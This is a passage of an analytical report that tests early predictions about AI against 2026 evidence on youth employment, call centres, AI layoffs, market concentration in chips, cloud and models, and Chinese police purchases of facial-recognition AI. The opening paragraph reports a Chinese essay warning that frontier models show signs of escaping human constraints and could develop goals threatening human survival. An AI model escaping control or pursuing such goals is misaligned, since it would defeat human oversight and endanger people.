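Shortly before that meeting, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an unusually stark essay on AI risk. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The essay also describes something close to a flash war, in which automated command systems leave less time for decisions and a software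 error quickly escalates a conflict. Qiushi repeated these warnings on its website on 27 November.

Chinese official writing had therefore moved some way from the scepticism about AGI that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025. Fear of losing control could make Beijing more willing to accept limits, or it could persuade Chinese leaders that very powerful AI is near and that they must not come second. The essay favours cooperation, but it also argues against Washington. Qing blames "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls, and says this has stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Beijing had published its own draft controls a month earlier.

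## Payroll and survey data on jobs

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected job losses if AI made it "increasingly attractive to substitute capital for labor". Millions of employers decide separately whom to hire, so no small group controls employment, whereas two governments could change the US–China race a great deal.

Suppose a customer service agent costs $20 an hour and answers five queries an hour, which works out to $4 a query. If software can answer a query equally well for $1, even an employer who wants to keep the staff has a reason to buy it. That reason becomes stronger if competitors buy the software and cut their prices.

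Employment can still rise when AI makes workers more productive. If AI helps each customer service agent answer 15% more queries, an employer needs 13% fewer agents for the same work (1/1.15 ≈ 0.87). But if lower prices bring in 20% more queries, the employer needs 4% more agents than before (1.20/1.15 ≈ 1.04). The effect on jobs therefore depends on both how customers respond and what the software can do.

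### Four kinds of harm to workers

People use "displacement" for several outcomes that do not always occur together:

- **Fewer hires.** Employers stop replacing people who leave. Nobody loses a job, but people looking for their first one have fewer to apply for.
- **Lost jobs.** Employers dismiss people who already work for them.
- **Lower wages.** People keep their jobs but earn less than they otherwise would.
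- **A smaller labour share.** Workers receive a smaller part of the income they help produce. If a company's income rises from $10 million to $12 million while its wage bill stays at $6 million, labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

Payroll records can show the first three. They leave out profits, so the studies below say little about the labour share.

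### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

To estimate AI's effect on jobs, researchers first need to know which jobs it could affect. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) developed a widely used measure of this. They divided each occupation into tasks and rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could save that much time alone, and half if it would need extra software. Anthropic instead publishes an index of actual use, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and records whether people hand the task over or work on it with the AI.

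Researchers then compare exposed and less exposed workers before and after a date such as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For example, a town might start with 1,000 young people in customer service and 1,000 in care work, which AI can hardly do. Two years later, it has 900 in customer service and 1,050 in care work. If customer service would otherwise have grown as fast as care work, it would also have 1,050 young workers, so the actual number is 14% lower.

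Several things could make this figure misleading. Perhaps employers hired 60 too many customer service agents during the pandemic and would have let them go anyway. In that case, the starting point should be 940, which would have grown to 987, making the shortfall only 9%. Higher interest rates could also exaggerate the shortfall if they hurt companies with call centres more than care homes. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. A US tax change that year also stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers.

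Comparing job growth between occupations can also overstate job losses when workers change occupation. If a town loses 100 customer service jobs, and care work grows by 50 jobs only because 50 people could not find customer service jobs, the gap between the two groups is 150 jobs, but the town has lost only 50.

### Young workers in American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied this kind of comparison to records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

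They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these companies had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

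The shortfall came from fewer hires. Young people in exposed jobs were leaving them less often than before, whereas mass dismissals would have increased departures. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed workers, although the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. A study of unemployment claims in California, however, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

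The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where Claude's users mainly hand over the task. It did not fall in the same way where they mainly work alongside the AI, and workers over 40 in those occupations did slightly better than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which new graduates have less of.

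They also tested other explanations. Leaving out computer occupations or technology companies changed little, which counts against both over-hiring in technology and the tax change as the main cause. They then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
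| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is hard to say which figure is right. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

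Part of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the others up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. That gain was gone by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

A bigger doubt is whether the figures hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could easily have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. ADP's companies are larger than average, so its records may miss some young people who found work at small firms. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers, but 19% is likely too high for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

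### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone at the company uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared people who actually used chatbots with similar people who did not. The researchers' latest survey covered 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including programmers, office clerks and journalists. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

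People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once the researchers subtracted this earlier difference, the effect on pay was almost exactly zero, and they could rule out an average change in pay or hours of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Most users who saved time spent it on other work tasks.

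Young people's employment also fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no faster at the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Encouragement could have lowered the share of young workers at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point, or 0.14 points across all workplaces (0.43 × 0.33). The actual decline was about 0.6 points, so encouragement explains less than a quarter of it.

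This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in young people's jobs, but Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge a limitation. An employer that has not introduced a chatbot might still stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work next year. If employers with and without chatbots did this equally, comparing them would show no effect. The researchers think such effects were small, partly because exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked. Their records also end 18 months before ADP's, and the American gap grew during those months.

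### Why other studies find little

In June 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks employment in the whole American economy, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their AI-exposed jobs would hardly change the total. The monthly household survey that the Budget Lab uses also includes too few young people in any one occupation to show such a fall reliably.

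Central-bank research has mostly found small effects on jobs so far. Economists including staff of the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed companies and found that many had adopted AI but few saw much effect on employment. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that AI raised productivity at European companies by about 4% without reducing employment. Both studies measure a company's total staff, so they would not show a shift from beginners to experienced workers.

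William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Fed offer a different explanation for young people's trouble finding work. In a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, employers keep their staff and hire few new people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that hiring of young people fell more in jobs exposed to AI than this would predict, including in jobs that require no degree. A weak job market and AI could both be contributing, since an employer with fewer vacancies may be quicker to try software instead.

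Results also vary between countries. Goldman Sachs found slower job growth in exposed industries since late 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, the South Korean site Newsway (2026) reported in August. Danish employers can hire and dismiss almost as easily as American ones, so employment law is unlikely to explain the difference between the Stanford and Danish findings. A likelier reason is that the two studies compared different things over different periods.

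One month's national figures are not conclusive. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement, because chatbots can do much of the work and employers can measure the savings. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

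Because a falling total could have many causes, Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew in step before ChatGPT, but call centres have since stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. Call-centre operators say they intend to save labour. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

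American government figures show a similar decline. The number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

Employers can shrink a call centre without dismissing anybody. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* examines an American survey that has followed the same people since 1997. About 8% of them had worked in a call centre at some point, but fewer than 2% did so at any one time, because most soon left and never came back. If 30 of every 100 agents leave each year, an employer can cut its staff by 5% in a year by replacing only 25 of them.

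In middle-income countries, Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of customer service agents who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who left by choice, so they do not measure the effect of dismissal, but they suggest that growth in better office jobs will not help most former agents. Call centres have also been a common way into office work for women and young people in poorer countries, and fewer vacancies make it harder for them to get that work, even if every current agent keeps a job.

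The Philippines has not followed the global trend. Its contact centres and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to the industry's association. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by removing language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

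Philippine employment may be growing partly because AI makes each Filipino agent more useful to foreign customers, while agents in richer countries lose work. The Philippine count covers more than call centres, it ends in 2025, and the association that publishes it wants to attract clients. The association has also lowered its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic target, since the new one still implies growth of about 4% a year. He adds that hiring might have been faster without automation, and that American proposals to discourage overseas call centres could also reduce it.

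### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Challenger counted 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November and 142,393 since January, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026).

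These numbers are based on what employers say. AI's share rose even though total announced cuts fell by 41%, which could mean that AI is replacing more people or that employers are giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. The November figure was more than 16 times October's. A few large announcements probably account for most of the jump, since AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. Some cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

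Executives have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, because investors may like that explanation better than weak sales or a past hiring mistake. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not support so large a role for AI. It cited advice from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast that a company's plan should name the work AI will change. That is a reasonable test. An insurer that needs fewer claims clerks after installing claims-processing software has a plausible case, while one that cuts every department by the same percentage probably does not. Without companies' internal records, nobody can say how many of the 142,393 cuts would have happened anyway.

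Employers can hide the role of AI as well as exaggerate it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with an overseas contractor after introducing AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, but none counted as a layoff at the bank. Layoff counts also leave out the graduates whom companies decided not to hire, and the payroll records suggest that most of AI's effect on jobs comes from this reduced hiring.

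### Would one employer's refusal matter?

An employer has choices about its staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced about 700 customer service workers with AI. According to Inquirer, the company saved money, but its customers became less satisfied and it hired a few people back. A company that dismisses competent staff before testing whether the software can do their work is culpable by the standard used here, because it could have foreseen the harm and a trial would have cost little.

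One company's refusal to automate would hardly change total employment, however. If a company employs 1,000 of an industry's 100,000 agents, and AI would let every company manage with 13% fewer people, its refusal saves at most 130 jobs, or 0.13% of the industry's total. It may save fewer, because customers can move to cheaper rivals. The Danish results suggest that the number of jobs saved could have been close to zero up to 2024, since workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed about as many people as those that did not. Labour displacement therefore passes the single-actor test for almost any employer, and probably for any one AI developer whose competitors sell similar software.

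Governments have more influence, because their taxes on wages and on investment in software affect which is cheaper. They can also pay for training, although Punongbayan warns that this helps only if it leads to jobs that employers are trying to fill.

Employers could also harm each other unintentionally by training fewer beginners. Beginners have long learned to do difficult tasks by doing simple ones first. A company that gives the simple tasks to AI saves money now and can hire experienced people from its competitors later. If every company does the same, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships, but a company that offers them alone bears the whole cost, and its rivals can recruit the apprentices once they are trained.

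## Market data on the concentration of AI firms

AI customers have far fewer suppliers to choose from than workers, who can in principle choose among millions of employers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned of monopoly if AI brought increasing returns to scale. By late 2026, one company sold most of the world's AI chips, but several companies competed hard to sell the models that run on them.

### Why size might win

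Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more users spends less on each. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training and $50 a year per user on computing. The larger company, with 500 million users, spends $70 per user, while the smaller one, with 50 million, spends $250. If both charge $100 a year, the larger company makes a $15 billion profit and the smaller one loses $7.5 billion. The larger company can then spend its profit on a better model and attract even more users.

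The advantage shrinks as the market grows. If both companies had ten times as many users, their costs would be $52 and $70, and the smaller one could make money too. But training budgets have grown along with the market. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training.

A high cost per user also weakens the advantage, and AI agents are expensive to serve. OpenRouter's platform gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average request from an agent on the platform in October contained 86,200 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

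*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that one model can both plan holidays and check computer code, so its developer can spread the training cost over many products. It predicted a market highly concentrated in a few companies.

User data could increase the advantage further, as Dafoe's 2018 agenda suggested. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds an application on another company's AI. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt that particular AI more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay with the supplier. If what it learns also works with a rival's AI, the original supplier finds it harder to keep the customer.

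Access to chips favours large companies too, because they can commit money years before a data centre opens.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

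Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts Anthropic's share of language model revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.4%, OpenAI's at 29.0%, Google's at 12.1% and Microsoft's at 7.2%. The other named companies had less than 5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 31.4² + 29.0² + 12.1² + 7.2² plus about 50 for the rest, or roughly 2,075. That is as concentrated as a market with about five equal companies (10,000/2,075 ≈ 4.8).

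Counting usage instead of revenue gives a much lower figure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used shares of activity on OpenRouter and got about 1,150, because customers there use cheap models heavily. The table also includes his scores for advanced packaging and for the machines that print chips. The scores for AI chips, cloud computing, model revenue and consumer assistants apply the same formula to published market shares:

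| Layer and measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | One company about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| Cloud computing, by revenue | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 |
| Language models, by revenue | Anthropic 31%, OpenAI 29%, Google 12% | About 2,075 |
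| Language models, by use on OpenRouter | Largest company 19% | About 1,150 |
| Consumer assistants, by monthly users | Meta 25%, OpenAI 21%, Google 21% | About 1,630 |

A high concentration score does not prove that a company can exploit its customers, since it may have won them with a better product. Its profits and how easily customers can switch to a competitor help show whether it can.

### Chips

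Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make its products, was 74.8%. Net income was $65.3 billion.

These accounts show increasing returns. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include chip design, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. A rival with a tenth of the sales and the same gross margin would have had about $8.7 billion in gross profit, so it would have lost money by matching Nvidia's spending.

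Nvidia's largest customers are also its most serious competitors. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products in that quarter, 56% of its data centre sales. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips on a large scale. But these chips still depend on the same few manufacturers, such as the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

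### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so a developer does not have to build its own data centres. The market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% over the year, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. The analyst behind the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

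Only companies with large profits from other businesses, or with patient investors, can spend enough to compete at the top of the AI market. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but the total is more than three times the yearly revenue of the whole generative AI market.

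Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

### Frontier models

Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in early 2026, even though OpenAI had about 900 million monthly users and Anthropic had 65 million, by Counterpoint Research's count. This suggests that users and their data did not decide the competition between the two firms.

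You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, tracked the change using each company's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. By late November, Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh.

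Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's revenue stood at $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. If OpenAI had a secure monopoly, one weak product would not have stalled its growth so easily.

Prices are also falling. On OpenRouter, the average price of a token fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026. Part of the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models and from agents rereading text they had already processed, which costs less than processing new text. The price of a given model probably fell by less.

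Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 78% of tokens on OpenRouter in late November, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much. Customers evidently think the best models are worth paying much more for. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so these shares may not hold for the whole market.

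Open-weight models limit the premium that companies can charge for closed ones, even when few people pay the makers of the open models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and that open-weight models are 6–7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A customer who can wait that long can use an open-weight model instead of paying more. Patience (2026) made this point in *Patience on AI* after Meta published an 816-billion-parameter model, days after it had released a closed model that he placed at the frontier with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

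*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that models will become like electricity, with many suppliers and prices close to cost. The premium for closed models shows that this has not happened yet. Anthropic and OpenAI are also increasing their lead over smaller companies. They took about 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, up 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. That figure excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, so it makes the market look more like a duopoly than it is.

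### Applications

Estimates for consumer assistants vary widely. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, gave ChatGPT a share of about 79% and Google's Gemini 12%. But Counterpoint Research counted 1.2 billion monthly users for Meta in April 2026 and a billion each for OpenAI and Google. The estimates probably differ because many people use Meta's and Google's assistants inside products they already had. Established companies can win these users at little cost, an advantage unrelated to training costs.

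Cohen and colleagues also found that each major model launch coincided with growth in the whole market, and that rivals gained users too. This is consistent with companies mostly finding new customers. But in a market growing this fast, almost any launch would coincide with growth. Competition may also get harsher once most potential customers have chosen a provider.

Smaller companies have succeeded with specialised products. The Decoder reported that Perplexity (search), ElevenLabs (voice) and Cognition (coding) had each passed $500 million in revenue. Many such companies pay to use models from developers that sell competing products.

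*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a developer that supplies models to rival applications could disadvantage them without raising its price, for example by giving them slower service. It proposes requiring equal treatment only from developers that have become gatekeepers. A companion paper models the danger with one dominant supplier, but notes that the real market had three large ones in April 2026. An application company can leave a supplier that treats it badly as long as the others treat it better.

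### How one layer gains from competition in another

Competition between model developers can strengthen a supplier they all need. Developers order more chips as they try to overtake each other, so Nvidia gains regardless of which developer wins.

The effect of a supplier's price on the cost of the final product depends on the supplier's share of that cost. If chips make up half the cost of an AI service, a 10% rise in their price raises the cost of the service by 5%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small part of the cost that even a large price rise barely changes the total, but a manufacturer that cannot get any must stop production. China produces about 99% of primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the main danger from such suppliers is losing the material.

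A few competing companies can also hold great power together. A customer can leave any one of three suppliers but not all three, and each supplier can see that the others would match any price cut. The leading AI companies are also tied to each other, though the concentration index treats them as independent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Google also competes with Anthropic and supplies it with chips. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

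### Scale and deliberate conduct

A company with more customers can have lower costs without anyone doing anything wrong. Some companies have also strengthened their positions through contracts and purchases, which are deliberate decisions.

In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Anthropic needs the computing power, and its long commitment helps Amazon build it. But the same commitment puts a very large customer partly out of reach of other cloud companies.

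Nvidia has moved to buy or license technology related to its own business. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a small maker of competing chips, and hired its founder. It has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Owning the site would let Nvidia favour models that run best on its chips, although doing so openly might drive users away.

### What authorities found and courts ordered

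In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of their partners' revenue, some influence over them and, in some cases, exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers, and expose sensitive information. They did not conclude that any of them broke the law.

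Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that the same three partnerships fell outside its merger rules. Those decisions were about whether it had the power to investigate, so they do not show that the partnerships were harmless.

International bodies have given similar warnings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found high concentration and barriers to entry in AI infrastructure, alongside rapid innovation. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that preferential partnerships with leading chip and cloud companies may give a few firms a lasting advantage. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, replies that intervening without evidence of a specific harm may discourage innovation and delay new competitors.

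The most important court order so far came from a case about search. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, in part by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals for search or for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He later limited default contracts to one year. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

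Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend new WhatsApp terms that would have shut out rival chatbots. A large developer such as OpenAI could survive without WhatsApp, but a new company might need it to reach people.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the US Justice Department was investigating the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged monopolistic practices.

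### Would a different choice have mattered?

The leading model developer could have done little to reduce concentration by acting differently. When OpenAI faltered in 2026, Anthropic took the lead and the two companies' combined share did not fall. Concentration among model developers therefore passes the single-actor test for the leader, though the market has a few strong companies rather than the monopoly that the 2019 article mentioned.

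Amazon and Google probably made more difference by funding a second large developer, Anthropic. If regulators had blocked their early investments, OpenAI might have faced weaker competition, unless other investors had supplied as much money and computing power. So the partnerships that worry regulators may have made the model market less concentrated, even though they strengthened the largest cloud companies.

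Opposition from regulators has already helped stop at least one merger in the chip industry. Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose designs many other companies use in their processors, but gave up in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued and European authorities raised objections. If the purchase had gone through, Amazon and Google would depend on Nvidia, their main chip supplier, for the designs of their own processors as well. Regulators face a similar choice over the proposed purchase of Hugging Face, which would be easier to block before the companies merge than to undo afterward. In November 2025 an American court rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, made more than a decade earlier.

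No American regulator can break up TSMC or ASML, and doing so might only reduce the world's supply of advanced chips. Governments can fund new factories instead, but these take years to build and must compete with companies that already have customers and experience.

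## Purchasing records and field studies of AI surveillance

Police and security agencies' purchases from AI companies provide evidence on two early predictions that are easy to confuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected privacy to erode, and Dafoe feared that AI would help authoritarian rulers suppress opposition and stay in power.

Loss of privacy and stronger authoritarian rule can each occur without the other. An advertising company can learn where millions of people sleep without helping any government stay in power, and a dictator can use facial recognition against a few hundred dissidents while most people notice no change. Records of data sales are therefore mainly evidence about privacy. Supporting the fear about authoritarian rule would require evidence that surveillance weakens opposition.

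### Police purchases and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for that evidence in China. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other security bodies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

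The researchers matched police purchases to unrest by quarter and prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

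It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Similarly, houses with many locks may be burgled more often than others, but only because people fit locks where burglars are active.

To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measures, such as rain and thunder, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial-recognition AI.

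Unrest predicted from the weather was less likely to materialize where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-point rise in predicted unrest went with a 0.92-point rise in actual unrest, both measured in standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69 points, about a quarter less. Cameras alone made no difference, but AI and cameras together cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half.

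AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that modern, well-run cities have less unrest. Accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

Unlike the weather, police AI was not distributed at random. Departments that bought more of it may also have had more informants or harsher commanders, which the data do not record. The estimate is also imprecise. With all controls included, the standard error implies a reduction of between about 2% and 54%. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

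Less unrest also doesn't prove that a regime has become entrenched. The Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before this technology arrived, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their study is good evidence for the mechanism Dafoe described, but it cannot show that the mechanism has kept any ruler in power.

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. These companies became about three times as likely to start exporting.

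### Sales to other countries

The same four economists studied the exports in a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They started from the sources behind a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein, then searched company websites and news for more deals. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

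They divided the importing countries using Polity scores, a standard rating of how democratic a government is:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more in total, partly because many of them are rich. To allow for such differences, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced technology, such as robots and genomic products. Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China, than their other purchases would suggest. Once the researchers made this comparison, they found no such pattern in American exports.

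Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and their imports of other advanced technology did not rise with unrest. Strong democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest. Unrest therefore probably caused some of the buying.

The study can't show what buyers did with the systems. It counts a camera network for a capital city and a small software licence as one deal each, and it includes some private buyers. Companies can keep awkward sales quiet, although leaving out American exports, where the researchers thought this most likely, changed the results little. Political institutions also got worse in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but the AI need not have caused the decline, since a government that has decided to crack down may buy cameras and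 weaken the courts at the same time.

On average, weak democracies and autocracies got about a quarter of their deals from China (2.2 of 8.5). If every Chinese company had refused to sell to them, about three-quarters of the recorded deals would have remained, even if no other exporter had stepped in.

### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

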